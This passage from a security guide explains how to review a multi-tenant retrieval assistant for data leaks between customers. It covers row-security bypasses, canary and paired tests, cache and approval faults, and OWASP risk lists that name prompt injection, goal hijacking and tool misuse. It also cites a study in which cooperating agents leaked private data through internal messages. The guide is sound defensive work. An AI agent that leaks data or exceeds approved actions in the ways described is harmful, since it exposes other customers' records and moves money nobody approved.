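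For stored records, the argument often rests on the database's row-level security. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has this feature. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database normally evaluates the policy on each row before any condition in the user's query. If row security is on and a table has no policy, nobody subject to it sees any rows. This is a good basis for the claim, but the documentation also describes several ways around the policy:

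| Way around the policy | How it could happen at Ledgerline | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Row security is off, as it is by default on a new table | A developer adds a table of payment notes and forgets to turn it on | Every table that holds tenant data has it on |
| The account owns the table or has a bypass right | The application connects with the account that created the tables | The application's account owns no tables and can't bypass policies |
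| A second policy widens the first | A new rule for auditors joins the tenant rule with "or" | The tenant rule is of the restrictive kind, which the database joins with "and" |
| A function runs with another account's rights | A monthly report function reads every firm's invoices | Someone has reviewed each such function |
| Integrity checks ignore the policy | Ana enters an invoice number and gets an error because Birch already uses it | Numbers have to be unique only within a tenant |

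The last row is a leak without any disclosed document. Ana never sees Birch's invoice, but the error reveals that it exists.

The argument also assumes that the database has no relevant bugs. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2024-10976* (2024) describes a bug that could make the database apply the wrong policy when it prepared a query under one role and reused it under another. This could affect a service that gave each firm its own role but shared connections between firms. Two earlier fixes had missed the bug. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713* (2025) describes a bug that let users read values a row policy was supposed to hide, through the samples of column values that the database keeps for planning queries. Two earlier fixes for this kind of bug had also missed it.

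The PostgreSQL project rated the severity of these flaws at only 4.2 and 3.1 out of 10, and both took some skill to exploit. Ledgerline's users couldn't easily exploit the sampling flaw as long as neither they nor the model can write raw database commands. But a reviewer who read every line of Ledgerline's own code in 2024 would have found neither flaw. Ledgerline should therefore state in its written argument which database version the argument relies on, and revisit the argument when a relevant security fix appears.

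### Negative tests, canaries and traces

In a negative test, Ana, a user from another tenant, requests a document that belongs to Birch and should get nothing. An empty result is evidence of isolation only if the request would otherwise have succeeded, so the reviewer should first confirm that a Birch user who sends the same words by the same route gets the document.

A report needs to give leakage results separately for each path and each pair of tenants. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) defines its main leakage rate over all ordered pairs of tenants, with a target of "approximately zero", and adds separate rates for leaked database credentials and for shared logs. With 200 tenants, one pair that leaks on every query would raise an average over all 39,800 pairs by only 0.0025 percentage points. A report that gives only the average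 could describe this as approximately zero, which would be false for that pair.

Canary documents can reveal leaks through paths that nobody thought to test. The reviewer plants a contract at Birch with a unique code, then searches Alder's answers, caches, files and logs for that code. This search can miss a leak if the model paraphrases the contract. For example, the canary might give Birch a discount of 17.3%, and Ana's answer might mention "a discount of just over 17%" without including the code. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage from memory, retrieval and tools, and found that exact matching missed some leaks that would be useful to an attacker. To catch paraphrased leaks as well, *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) combined canary matching with a search for structured fields and a language model that judges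 whether the text discloses a protected fact.

A canary must contain an unusual fact as well as a code, and it must resemble real documents. If nobody would search for the planted contract, its absence from Ana's results isn't evidence that tenants are kept apart. The reviewer should use ordinary wording and name a supplier that the tenants share, so that the contract would rank near the top of her results without a filter.

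Production traces cover the odd requests and combinations of permissions that test authors don't think of. A nightly job can search them for any passage whose owner differs from the tenant in the token. It should look up the owner in the original document system, because a mislabelled passage looks correct in the index. But even a perfect trace can't prove noninterference, because that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without Birch, and a trace of a single run records only what happened.

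### Why leaks count at retrieval

The tests should examine what the retriever returned as well as the final answer. Huang and colleagues distinguish internal exposure, the private items that a system selects, from external leakage, the items someone can recover from its output. If U is the set of items selected for Ana's request and V is the set recoverable from the answer, a test of the answer checks only V. For isolation, the condition should be

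U ∩ D_Birch = ∅

where D_Birch is everything Birch has stored.

The content of V also depends on the tester's skill. Huang and colleagues found that leakage fell sharply with weakly designed prompts, and that general requests for "all context" often failed. A reviewer who tries a few blunt questions might miss a leak that a better question would reveal. The retriever's output doesn't depend on how well a question gets the model to quote its context.

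El Yagoubi and colleagues measured how much an audit of answers can miss. They recorded 4,979 runs across 1,000 scenarios and five models. In each run, agents held private data but needed only part of it for the task. When several agents worked together, 27.2% of runs leaked private data in the final output, while 68.9% leaked it in at least one of three places: the output, messages between agents or shared memory. An audit of the output alone would therefore have missed the leak in 41.7% of these runs, or about three in five of those with any leak.

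The final outputs of single-agent systems leaked more often, at 43.2%, so an audit of answers alone would have rated the move to several agents as an improvement. These figures don't measure leakage between tenants, because the study also counts unnecessary sharing among agents that serve the same user. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may share less. But the gap arose because nobody inspected the internal messages, which a better model doesn't change.

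To measure leaks at retrieval, Ledgerline has to record it. Here is a trace record for Ana's question about Marlow Paper:

| Field | Value | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 7f3c-0192 | The same identifier appears in the logs of every component involved |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 10:02:14 UTC | The token was valid at this time |
| Subject and actor | ana-207, ledgerline-assistant | Ana's identity reached the retriever |
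| Tenant, from the verified token | alder | It matches the login service's own record |
| Answer cache | Not used | If it was used, the key and the source of the stored answer |
| Search route | Vector | Each route has traces of its own |
| Filter applied | tenant = alder AND readers include ana-207, clerks or finance | The condition is complete and came from trusted code |
| Permission version | 318 | It was current at the time |
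| Returned by the search | INV-5521/2, INV-5521/3, PO-1180/1 | The document system lists Alder as the owner of all three |
| Removed by the live check | PO-1180/1 | Ana had lost access since the last import |
| Given to the model | INV-5521/2, INV-5521/3 | Nothing appears here that the search didn't return |
| Tools called | None | If any, the arguments and the owner of each result |
| Recipients | ana-207 | Everyone listed may read both passages |

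The record contains identifiers instead of text so that the trace log doesn't become another source of leaks. It lists what the search returned separately from what the model received, because otherwise the live check could hide a broken search filter for months.

### A test matrix for Alder and Birch

Each cell in this table gives the passing result. The accountant works for both firms. The last column applies after Birch has closed its account on a copy of the test system.

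| Path | Separate requests | Simultaneous requests | The accountant | After Birch leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Ana finds no Birch passage by any route | Each of 1,000 overlapping searches returns only the caller's passages | A session for Alder returns nothing from Birch | No route returns a Birch passage, even after Ledgerline restores a backup |
| Cache | A clerk at Birch repeats Ana's question and gets Birch's answer | Both ask it at the same moment and get their own firm's figure | The same question gets a different answer in each firm's session | Birch's stored answers are gone |
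| Memory | A note saved at Birch never appears for Ana | Two notes saved together each stay with the right firm | A note from an Alder session doesn't appear in a Birch session | Birch's notes are gone, and the accountant keeps Alder's |
| Files | Ana can't open a Birch file even with its identifier | Two uploads with the same name stay separate | A session for Alder can't open a Birch file | Old identifiers and links fail |
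| Tools | A lookup refuses a Birch invoice number | Calls that share a connection return the right firm's rows | The model can't change the firm through an argument | Birch's scheduled jobs and stored tokens fail |
| Logs | Omar's audit page shows only Alder's entries | Entries from overlapping requests carry the right tenant | Each entry names the firm of that session | No other tenant can read Birch's entries |

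The table has 24 cells, and each needs a second test with the firms reversed, which makes 48 tests. Some cells need more than two, since search may have separate vector, keyword and graph routes.

Simultaneous requests can expose faults that never appear when one tester works alone. The PostgreSQL documentation describes one that could affect the accountant. Suppose the row policy looks up the accountant's firms in a membership table. An administrator at Birch removes the accountant and, in the same transaction, writes a new price into a contract. If the accountant has just asked to read that row for an update, the request waits until the administrator's transaction is complete. The database can then return the new price while checking access against the old membership. The accountant sees a price that Birch wrote after deciding to exclude them, even though the administrator made the changes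 in a safe order. To test for this, the reviewer has to repeat the removal many times while requests are running.

Tests for a departed tenant are easy to forget because no one at Birch remains to report a problem. Ledgerline may have to keep some of Birch's records for legal reasons, but no other tenant should be able to reach them. Another test is to create a new tenant after Birch has left. If Ledgerline reuses Birch's tenant number, the new firm may get access to any data the deletion missed.

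### The paired run

A paired run tests noninterference directly by comparing two runs that differ only in Birch's data:

1. The reviewer makes two identical copies of the test system, with the same data, software and settings.
2. In one copy, the reviewer changes only Birch's data by adding, editing and deleting documents.
3. A script sends the same requests from Alder's users to both copies, in the same order.
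4. The script compares the identifiers of the documents retrieved for each request, including their order.

For every query q, the results should satisfy

R(q, D_Alder ∪ D_Birch) = R(q, D_Alder ∪ D′_Birch)

where R is the ordered list of identifiers that Alder's user retrieves and D′_Birch is Birch's changed data. Comparing identifiers avoids the problem that a model may word the same answer differently each time. In one of the runs, the reviewer should delete Birch's data altogether and leave out its earlier requests, which comes closest to the original definition.

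Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014), in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*, used the same idea to test designs for small abstract computers that label data as secret or public. Their software generated pairs of programs that differed only in secret values and looked for a difference in the public results. In the first pair that failed, the secret was a 0 or a 1, and the program used it to choose where in memory to write a public number. Anyone could infer the secret from the public number's position, but a search for copied secrets would have missed this leak because the secret itself never appeared in the public memory.

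Ledgerline's retriever can fail in a similar way. Suppose it fetches 25 candidates and only then removes those that Ana may not read. Birch adds 25 invoices from Marlow Paper that all rank above Alder's, and Ana's results drop from five passages to none. She receives no text from Birch, so the negative tests and canaries all pass. But the paired run fails, as it should, because someone at Alder could infer from the missing results that another firm has started buying heavily from Marlow.

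Keyword search can let Birch's documents change the order of Alder's results, because many engines give more weight to rare words and count rarity across the whole index. Ledgerline can calculate the weights separately for each tenant, or accept the effect and record it as an exception to the claim. Building some vector indexes also involves chance, so the reviewer should first compare two unchanged copies. If those differ, the test needs an exact search or many repetitions.

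The choice of changes matters as much as the comparison. Hriţcu and colleagues found that how they generated random programs greatly affected how quickly they found bugs. Random text in Birch's index would rarely compete with Alder's invoices in search results, so useful changes involve the same suppliers, invoice numbers and file names as Alder's data. The study also found that checking each step can be much more effective than comparing only the end results. At Ledgerline, the script can compare Alder's cache entries and stored memories after every request, which would reveal a misplaced note before anyone retrieved it.

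When a run fails, the reviewer can undo half of Birch's changes and try again, repeating until only one document causing the difference remains. Hriţcu and colleagues automated a similar reduction because a small example is much easier for engineers to understand.

### The filter-off test

A test suite that reports no leaks may be unable to detect them. The reviewer should therefore disable the tenant filter in a test system with invented data and confirm that the suite then reports leaks. The unfiltered configurations in Arceo and Narsing's experiment provided this check. They leaked on nearly every cross-tenant probe, so weak probes do not explain why there were no leaks with the filter on.

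The reviewer should disable one control at a time and check that at least one specific test fails. Hriţcu and colleagues judged their testing methods by deliberately inserting bugs and measuring how well each method found them, and their best methods found more than 45. For Ledgerline, the faults might include a missing filter on keyword search, a cache key without the tenant, a file store that skips the ownership check and a database connection that keeps the previous user's tenant. If the suite still passes with the file check removed, it provides no evidence that tenants' files are kept apart.

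A second layer of protection can hide a failure in the first. If Ledgerline disables the search filter but leaves the live permission check running, the check keeps Birch's passages from reaching the model, and a test that examines only the model's context will pass. The test suite therefore has to examine each layer's output separately.

The switch that disables the filter is itself a risk, so it should exist only in the test build, and the reviewer should confirm that the production system ignores it.

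### How much zero leaks can show

Suppose the reviewer sends n probes and none of them leaks. If each probe has the same chance p of leaking, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations. The same arithmetic applies to probes:

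| Independent probes with no leaks | 95% upper bound on the leakage rate |
|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 300 cross-tenant probes in Arceo and Narsing's experiment are compatible with a leakage rate of nearly 1%, if the probes count as independent. The 90 injection probes are compatible with a rate of about 3.3%, but that figure is too low because only 56 of them retrieved anything forbidden when the filter was off and the server ran the loop. The other 34 would have passed without any filter, so they are weak evidence that it works. Counting only the 56 raises the upper bound to about 5%.

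A low leak rate can still mean many leaks. If Ledgerline handles 20,000 queries a day that could return another firm's data, a rate of 0.1% would mean 20 leaks a day.

The formula also has conditions that these tests rarely meet. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states that the events must be independent and have a constant probability. But software faults are mostly systematic. If the vector search has its filter, 300 rewordings of one question will all pass, and nearly all will fail if it doesn't, so rewordings after the first few add almost no evidence.

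Suppose Ledgerline has 12 routes to its data and the reviewer sends 25 probes through each. If all the probes on a route pass or fail together, the 300 probes amount to only 12 observations, and the upper bound is 22% instead of 1%. If the reviewer sends all 300 through the vector search, they provide no evidence about the other 11 routes, one of which may leak every time. Testing every route, with a filter-off control for each, is therefore better than sending more probes through one. Once the reviewer has tested all 12, they don't need to estimate anything about untested routes, though there may be a thirteenth that nobody listed.

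Attackers also choose their queries deliberately. If one query in 1,000 leaks, someone who tries 5,000 independent queries has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that does. They can then repeat it at will, which brings their leakage rate close to 100%. Xu and colleagues separate attacks on a known target from broader attacks, which cover many queries or adapt as they go. In their review, 31 of 64 studies on attacks dealt with the broader kind, compared with 2 of 56 on defences and 1 of 15 on evaluation. Published tests therefore seldom measure what a patient attacker can do, so Ledgerline's reviewer should let a tester see each result before choosing the next query.

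The formula is more useful for faults that depend on chance, such as two requests colliding on a shared connection. If 3,000 overlapping pairs of requests produce no leak, the leak rate per pair is probably below 0.1% under that load. A heavier load could raise the rate, so the test should match the load in Ledgerline's busiest hour.

### What a SOC 2 report adds

Ledgerline's customers can't run most of these tests themselves, so they often ask for a SOC 2 report instead. In it, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

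Such a report can be good evidence of how Ledgerline operates. It may show that a second engineer approves each code change, that former employees lose their accounts promptly and that someone investigates alerts. This supports the argument from design, which depends on nobody being able to remove a mandatory filter unnoticed.

Ledgerline's audit report does not show noninterference. The criteria require a company to restrict access to data, but they don't prescribe a paired run or a set of cross-tenant probes. Ledgerline's management describes the system and its controls, and the auditor tests those controls, often on a sample. An auditor might test tenant separation by reading a configuration page, without ever signing in as one customer to request another's records. Either test can support a clean opinion.

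The audit report's scope matters as much as the auditor's opinion. If Ledgerline launched its assistant after the audit period ended, the report does not cover it. The report may also exclude the company that hosts the model or the search index, in which case customers would need that company's own report. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate usually gives customers even less detail, because it certifies the company's system for managing security and normally comes without the auditor's test results.

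Alder should therefore read the system description and the list of tests before the auditor's opinion. If neither mentions the assistant or the separation of customers, Alder can ask Ledgerline for the test matrix, the date of the last run and the results with the filter switched off.

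## How does a reviewer run the checklist and reach a decision?

Ledgerline's review has to end in a decision, because customers can read an audit report but only Ledgerline can stop the release. Ledgerline can release the assistant, release it without a particular feature, or hold it back.

### Who takes part

The engineers who built the assistant have to take part, because they know the code and can explain odd log entries. The reviewer also needs whoever runs the login service, the owner of each tool and data source, and someone with the authority to delay the release. The lead reviewer should come from outside the team that built the assistant and shouldn't report to the manager responsible for the release deadline.

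The builder should not be the only judge because builders test the system they meant to build. A developer who believes that every search goes through one filtered module will test that module and never think of a job that bypasses it, so the code and the tests share the same mistake. This can happen without a deadline, though a deadline makes it worse.

A small company with no separate security team can ask an engineer from another product to choose the test accounts and run the tests that can block the release. If an outsider can do only part of the work, it should be the tenant isolation tests, since a mistake there harms customers who had no say in the design. The builder can propose a severity for each fault and repair it, but someone else should confirm the severity and the repair.

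### The order of work

1. Fix the scope. The reviewer lists the features, data sources, tools and kinds of tenant under review, with the exact versions of the software, the model and the system prompt. Each exclusion needs the name of whoever covers it.
2. Draw the request path. The reviewer draws it from the code and a traced request, since design documents go out of date. Scheduled jobs, links and MCP servers each need their own path.
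3. Collect configurations and logs. These come from the running system and include decoded tokens, database policies, cache keys, the job schedule, the tool list and the destination allowlist.
4. Run the tests. For each forbidden request, the reviewer first confirms that someone with the right access can make it successfully.
5. Interview the owners. The reviewer asks about exceptions, such as what the team does when the permission service is down and which accounts the support staff use.
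6. Record the findings. Each one gets its evidence, a severity, an owner and a date for the repair.
7. Decide. The person with authority over the release applies rules that the company wrote before the review began.
8. Retest. The reviewer repeats the test that failed and any others that the repair could affect.

The reviewer interviews owners after running the tests, so the questions can address particular log entries. An owner's answer is not evidence of a pass, but it often suggests another test, so the reviewer may alternate between steps 4 and 5. A configuration file isn't enough to establish a pass either. Okta's *How to Secure RAG Workflows* points out that logs of each retrieval and tool call let an auditor confirm that the software enforced a control, not just that someone configured it.

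The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* describe a similar process. The auditor first checks that the scope explicitly includes AI functions, and later follows each finding through triage, assignment, repair and validation. The auditor also checks whether the company uses past audits to plan new ones. At Ledgerline, that means reading the risks accepted in the last review before setting the scope of the next one.

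### The checklist

To pass an item, Ledgerline needs all the evidence listed in that item's row. An item also fails if nobody could run the test. Marking an item "not applicable" requires a written reason. If an item with "Yes" in the last column fails, Ledgerline can't release the affected feature until it has repaired the fault and passed the retest.

| Item | Question | Evidence that counts as a pass | Typical failure | Does a failure block release? |
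|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity 1 | Does every request to the retriever and the tools identify the user or a named job? | A traced request has the right subject and actor in every log | A scheduled job or a fallback uses a broad service identity | Yes |
| Identity 2 | Does each tool reject the wrong tokens? | It refuses a missing token, an expired one and one for another service | The tool checks the signature but not the audience | Yes |
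| Identity 3 | Does each tool check the user's right to the particular item? | Omar can issue a refund reserved for him, and Ana can't | The tool checks only the token's scope | Yes |
| Identity 4 | Does a withdrawn right stop working on time? | Repeated tests stay within the documented limit | A stored decision or refresh token outlives the withdrawal | If there is no limit |
| Identity 5 | Does every scheduled job have an owner, narrow rights and an end date? | The job register matches the live schedule | A job still runs for someone who has left | If the job reads restricted data |
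| Retrieval 1 | Does trusted code filter every search route by tenant and ACL? | Forbidden queries return nothing on any route, but work for someone with access | An older keyword search has no filter | Yes |
| Retrieval 2 | Is the filter out of reach of the model, the user and the client? | Direct calls with missing or altered fields return nothing extra | The model chooses the tenant | Yes |
| Retrieval 3 | Does the retriever fail closed? | It refuses requests while the permission service is off, and hides documents that lack a tenant or an ACL | An empty ACL makes a document public | Yes |
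| Retrieval 4 | Are the permissions in the index current? | The measured delay stays within the limit, and a failed import raises an alert | Imports stop and nobody notices | If there is no limit |
| Retrieval 5 | Can users find what they are allowed to read? | The smallest tenant finds a set of its own known documents | Late filtering leaves its results empty | No |
| Egress 1 | Does trusted code check every recipient? | Adding an outside address to a finished draft triggers a new check | Only the sender's rights count | If the assistant can send or share |
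| Egress 2 | Can data reach only approved destinations? | A harmless marker never reaches the test server by any route | Images, link previews or saved files load remote content | Yes |
| Egress 3 | Does someone control each destination and trace setting? | Each has an owner and a review date, and changing it needs approval | A developer can redirect another tenant's traces | If a change needs no approval |
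| Egress 4 | Do prompts from links wait for the user? | A test link runs nothing until Ana presses send | Opening the link runs the prompt | Yes |
| Approval 1 | Does code stop every sensitive action for approval? | Each tool has a class, and code refuses a tool without one | New tools run automatically by default | Yes |
| Approval 2 | Does an approval cover only the exact action? | Changing any one argument makes the tool refuse | The fingerprint leaves out the amount | Yes |
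| Approval 3 | Does an approval expire and work only once? | Late and repeated calls fail | One approval covers several refunds | Yes |
| Approval 4 | Does the right person approve? | Omar can't approve his own request, and his approval can't open a Birch contract | The model fills in the approver | Yes |
| Approval 5 | Can approvers judge what they see? | The text matches the arguments, and approvers reject a planted bad request | People accept everything within seconds | If the text is wrong |
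| Tenant 1 | Does the inventory list every shared store and service? | It matches the traces, the configurations and the job schedule | Nobody listed the error log or the test data | If an unlisted place holds tenant data |
| Tenant 2 | Do caches, memory and files keep users and tenants apart? | The same question or identifier from another user returns only what that user may read | The cache key is the question alone | Yes |
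| Tenant 3 | Does the separation hold under load? | Overlapping requests return only the caller's data | A reused connection keeps the previous tenant | Yes |
| Tenant 4 | Do Alder's results stay the same when Birch's data changes? | A paired run returns the same identifiers in the same order | Birch's documents crowd out or reorder Alder's | If Birch's text or identifiers reach Alder |
| Tenant 5 | Does a departed tenant's data stay out of reach? | No route returns it, even after Ledgerline restores a backup | A new tenant inherits the old tenant number | Yes |
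| Tenant 6 | Would the tests detect a missing control? | At least one test fails for each control the reviewer switches off | The tests still pass with the filter off | Yes |

Tenant 6 blocks release even though it exposes no data by itself, because without it the other passes mean very little.

The reviewer should not turn the table into a score. Ledgerline would score 96% with 24 passes and one failure, even if that failure were a cache that gives Alder's answers to Birch.

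### Severity and the release decision

Two failures of the same item can do very different amounts of harm, so each finding also needs a severity.

| Severity | What can happen | Decision | Who may accept the risk | Longest acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Data reaches another tenant, or money moves or rights change without a valid approval | Block | Nobody | None |
| High | Someone reads restricted data in their own tenant, or data can reach an unapproved destination | Block | Nobody before release; in a running service, a senior executive, with the affected tenant's consent | 14 days |
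| Medium | A control misses its documented limit, or one tenant's data affects another's results without revealing any content | Release with a repair date | The executive in charge of the product and the head of security, together | 90 days |
| Low | Nothing leaks, but users lose results or a log lacks a useful field | Release | The product owner | Until the next review, and at most a year |

These periods are judgments, and another company might reasonably choose different ones. Having an end date matters more than the exact length of the period, since a risk accepted without an end date tends to become permanent. Each acceptance should record who agreed, the reason, the temporary safeguard and the end date. If the date passes without a repair, Ledgerline switches the feature off. An extension should need approval from someone more senior than whoever first accepted the risk.

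Only those who will bear the harm can agree to it. Omar could agree that Alder's clerks might be able to see one of Alder's contracts for two weeks while Ledgerline repairs a fault. Ledgerline can't agree on Birch's behalf to let Alder read Birch's contracts, so nobody may accept a leak between tenants. The builder and the reviewer shouldn't accept risks either, because the builder wants the release and the reviewer would be judging their own finding.

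Many risk methods multiply harm by likelihood. The severity table leaves out likelihood because testers can estimate the frequency of some accidents but not of deliberate misuse. A leak that requires two people to type the same words can therefore still delay a release, even if an engineer considers it too improbable. Likelihood is still useful for deciding which of two equally severe faults to repair first.

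A reviewer can block one feature without blocking the rest. Ledgerline can release its chat without refunds if the reviewer confirms that the refund tool refuses every call. If the service is already running, its operator can switch the feature off, as Asana did with its MCP server.

### A complete review of Ledgerline

Ledgerline is preparing to release an assistant that chats, writes nightly summaries and handles refunds. Ledgerline's head of security makes a test copy with invented documents and a simulated bank, and plants three faults in it. The reviewer is an engineer from another product who isn't told what the faults are.

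The review covers both tenants, the vector and keyword searches, the answer cache, and the tools for email, invoice lookup and refunds. It excludes Ledgerline's server administrators, whom the company's SOC 2 audit covers, and the model provider's systems, which a contract manager checks separately.

The reviewer traces a question from Ana, and every log names her correctly. But the live job schedule contains a summary job that isn't on the engineers' diagram, so the reviewer adds its path and tests it too. The tests reveal all three planted faults:

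| | Nightly summary | Answer cache | Refund approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Add a contract that only Omar may read, then wait for Ana's summary | Ana asks what "we" owe Marlow Paper, then a clerk at Birch asks the same | Omar approves a refund of $480, then the assistant requests $4,800 |
| Correct result | Ana's summary leaves out the contract | The clerk gets Birch's balance, $2,940 | The tool refuses |
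| Actual result | Ana's summary gives the contract's 12% discount | The clerk gets Alder's balance, $6,200 | The simulated bank receives $4,800 |
| Evidence of the cause | The retriever's log has a service identity as the subject and a filter on the tenant alone | The clerk's trace has a cache hit and no search | The stored fingerprint covers the payment and the payee but not the amount |
| Failed items | Identity 1 and Retrieval 1 | Tenant 2 | Approval 2 |
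| Severity | High | Critical | Critical |

A review that tested only the chat would have missed the leak in the nightly summary, because the chat never shows Ana the discount. The summary job runs at two in the morning, when nobody is logged in, so it searches under an identity that is allowed to read every Alder document. Okta lists over-broad retriever accounts like this one among common mistakes. The tenant filter still works, so nothing from Birch appears and the severity is high instead of critical, but the leak needs no attacker and happens every night.

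Ledgerline's engineers repair it by having the job run a separate search for each recipient, with a delegated token that names that person. ISC2's *Secure RAG Pipeline as a Data Access Layer* (2026) recommends a database that checks the human user's identity on every query, so that the service account becomes "a transport mechanism, not an authorization boundary". A simpler repair would be to write one summary for the whole firm from documents that everyone on the mailing list may read, but it would leave out the contracts Omar needs.

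In the retest, Omar's summary includes the contract and Ana's does not. The reviewer also revokes Ana's access to an invoice shortly before the job runs and confirms that her summary omits it. Finally, the reviewer switches off the authorization server. The job correctly fails and raises an alert, whereas the old code would have kept running under the service identity.

The cache fault doesn't show in the retriever's log, so an engineer first suspects that the model generated a false figure. The reviewer switches off the cache and repeats the question, and the clerk gets Birch's balance, which confirms that the cache was the cause. The engineers add the tenant, the user and the permission version to the cache key and delete every answer stored under the old key.

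The reviewer then repeats the test in both directions, between Ana and Omar, after a change in Ana's rights, and with users from both firms asking at the same time. In one more test, Ana repeats her own question with nothing changed. Her trace must contain a cache hit, because a cache that never returns anything would pass all the other tests.

Ledgerline should keep the failing test and run it automatically with every new version. GitLab's *Security Architecture* describes a similar practice for a service that answers queries for many organizations, where automatic tests must verify that the service rejects queries that lack an organization filter, contain an invalid organization number or cross organizations. GitLab also counts the queries it blocks and triggers a critical alert on any attempt to cross a tenant boundary. GitLab's tests are good ones for Ledgerline's retriever, but they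 would have missed the cache fault because returning a stored answer involves no query, so Ledgerline also needs a test that compares the answers users receive.

Omar would not have seen the refund fault, because his approval page displayed $480, which he was right to accept. The reviewer found the gap by changing one argument at a time. The tool rejected a new payee and a new payment but accepted a new amount. The larger refund also exceeded Alder's $2,000 threshold for requiring a second approver, so the fault bypassed two controls.

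The engineers add the amount and currency to the fingerprint and cancel all outstanding approvals, because their fingerprints lack both. A better approval screen alone would not have helped, because the refund tool still has to check the call. AWS says Amazon Bedrock Agents, for example, can pause before a function runs and return its name and parameter values for the user to confirm, while the customer's application provides the approval screen. This shows the approver the right details but does not replace the tool's check. In the retest, the tool refuses a refund of $4,800, then one of 480 pounds, then an attempt to reuse an approval. It accepts the exact refund that Omar approved, but only one time.

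The review also reveals a fault that nobody planted. In the paired run, changing Birch's documents reorders two of Alder's results in 3 of 400 requests, because the keyword search measures how rare a word is across both firms' documents. No text or identifier from Birch reaches Alder, so the severity is medium. The head of security and the executive in charge of the product accept the risk for 90 days while the engineers change the search to calculate its weights separately for each tenant. Ledgerline tells both firms about the effect.

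After the first round of tests, Ledgerline could release the chat alone, with the cache, summaries and refunds switched off, but it chooses to wait for the repairs. Because the summary repair changes how the retriever receives identities, the reviewer repeats every item that can block release, not just the failed ones. All of them pass, and Ledgerline releases the assistant with one accepted risk, which has a set repair date.

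### Changes that trigger a new review

A decision applies to the version the reviewer tested. After a material change, Ledgerline can usually repeat part of the checklist instead of all of it:

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The assistant can edit supplier records | Identity 2 and 3, Egress 2, all approval items and Tenant 1 |
| New data source | Alder connects its SharePoint files | All retrieval items, Egress 1 and Tenant 1 |
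| New model | The provider retires the current one | Retrieval 2, Egress 2 and 4, Approval 2 and 5, and Tenant 1 and 2 |
| New cache | Ledgerline starts storing finished summaries | Identity 4 and all tenant items |
| New tenant type | An accounting firm joins with 60 clients of its own | Identity 3, and all retrieval and tenant items |
| New route to existing data | Customers can query invoices through an MCP server | The whole checklist |

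Each partial review should include the filter-off test for the controls it covers.

If an access test passes with the old model and fails with the new one, the system was probably already missing a control, and the test passed only because the old model refused the request. A model change also affects the tenant items, because a new provider may store prompts or share its cache differently.

A new tenant type is easy to miss because the software may not change. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant RAG with Amazon Bedrock and Verified Permissions* describes a design that controls which departments within a single tenant can read which documents. If a company later sells that service to outside customers, a missing filter would expose one customer's files to another, instead of only exposing files between departments. Ledgerline has a related problem with the accounting firm in the table, because it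 has to decide whether the firm is one tenant or 61.

Engineers can't always tell which changes matter, so the deployment system should compare each new version with the reviewed one. If the tools, data sources, model, cache keys or permitted destinations differ, it should stop the release until a reviewer has looked at the difference. A reworded help page needs no review, and neither does a reworded system prompt unless an access rule depends on it. Suppliers can change a hosted service without warning, so Ledgerline should pin the model version where it can, and the contract should require notice of other changes.

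Incidents and relevant security fixes should trigger a review of the controls they affect. Ledgerline should also repeat the whole checklist once a year, because small changes can combine to create a fault that none would have caused alone.

### Published checklists

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) from OWASP is the broadest of the published checklists. The current stable version, 1.0, has 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters, covering topics from training data to logging. The requirements on access control, vector databases, agents, MCP and logging overlap most with an authorization review. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels, and OWASP advises that most production systems meet at least Level 2. A companion wiki lists suggested audit steps and evidence for each requirement.

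AISVS deliberately leaves out governance and risk assessment, so Ledgerline still has to decide which failures block a release and who may accept a risk. The result also depends on which AISVS level the reviewer applies. In an April 2026 draft of the chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, Level 1 required software to block financial transfers and similar actions until a person approved them. Only Level 2 required the approval to be tied to the exact parameters, limited to one use and set to expire. Under that wording, Ledgerline's faulty refund approval could have met Level 1.

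The released chapter still covers human approval for high-impact actions, according to *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary by Beard, a consultant at the security-testing company LRQA. But OWASP changed some of the numbering between the draft and the release, so a supplier that claims to meet a requirement should cite both the version and the number.

The Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026) is a ranked list of risks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new edition ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency, which means giving an assistant more power than it needs, was sixth in the previous edition. OWASP gave a quarter of the weight in the ranking to 6,639 recorded incidents and the rest to practitioners' judgment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security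 problems...*. Steve Wilson, who co-led the project and works for a security company, recommends read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

That advice fits Ledgerline well, but a general ranking is a poor guide to which risks should block a particular release. Okta places leaks between tenants under weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, which rank only ninth on the 2026 list, but at Ledgerline such a leak is always critical. Okta's page uses the 2025 numbering, in which the same risk was eighth, so reviewers should cite the edition along with the number.

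OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and exploitation of people's trust in agents, so it covers more of the approval problem than OWASP's list for language models. OWASP says both lists are meant to raise awareness and refers readers to AISVS for detailed controls.

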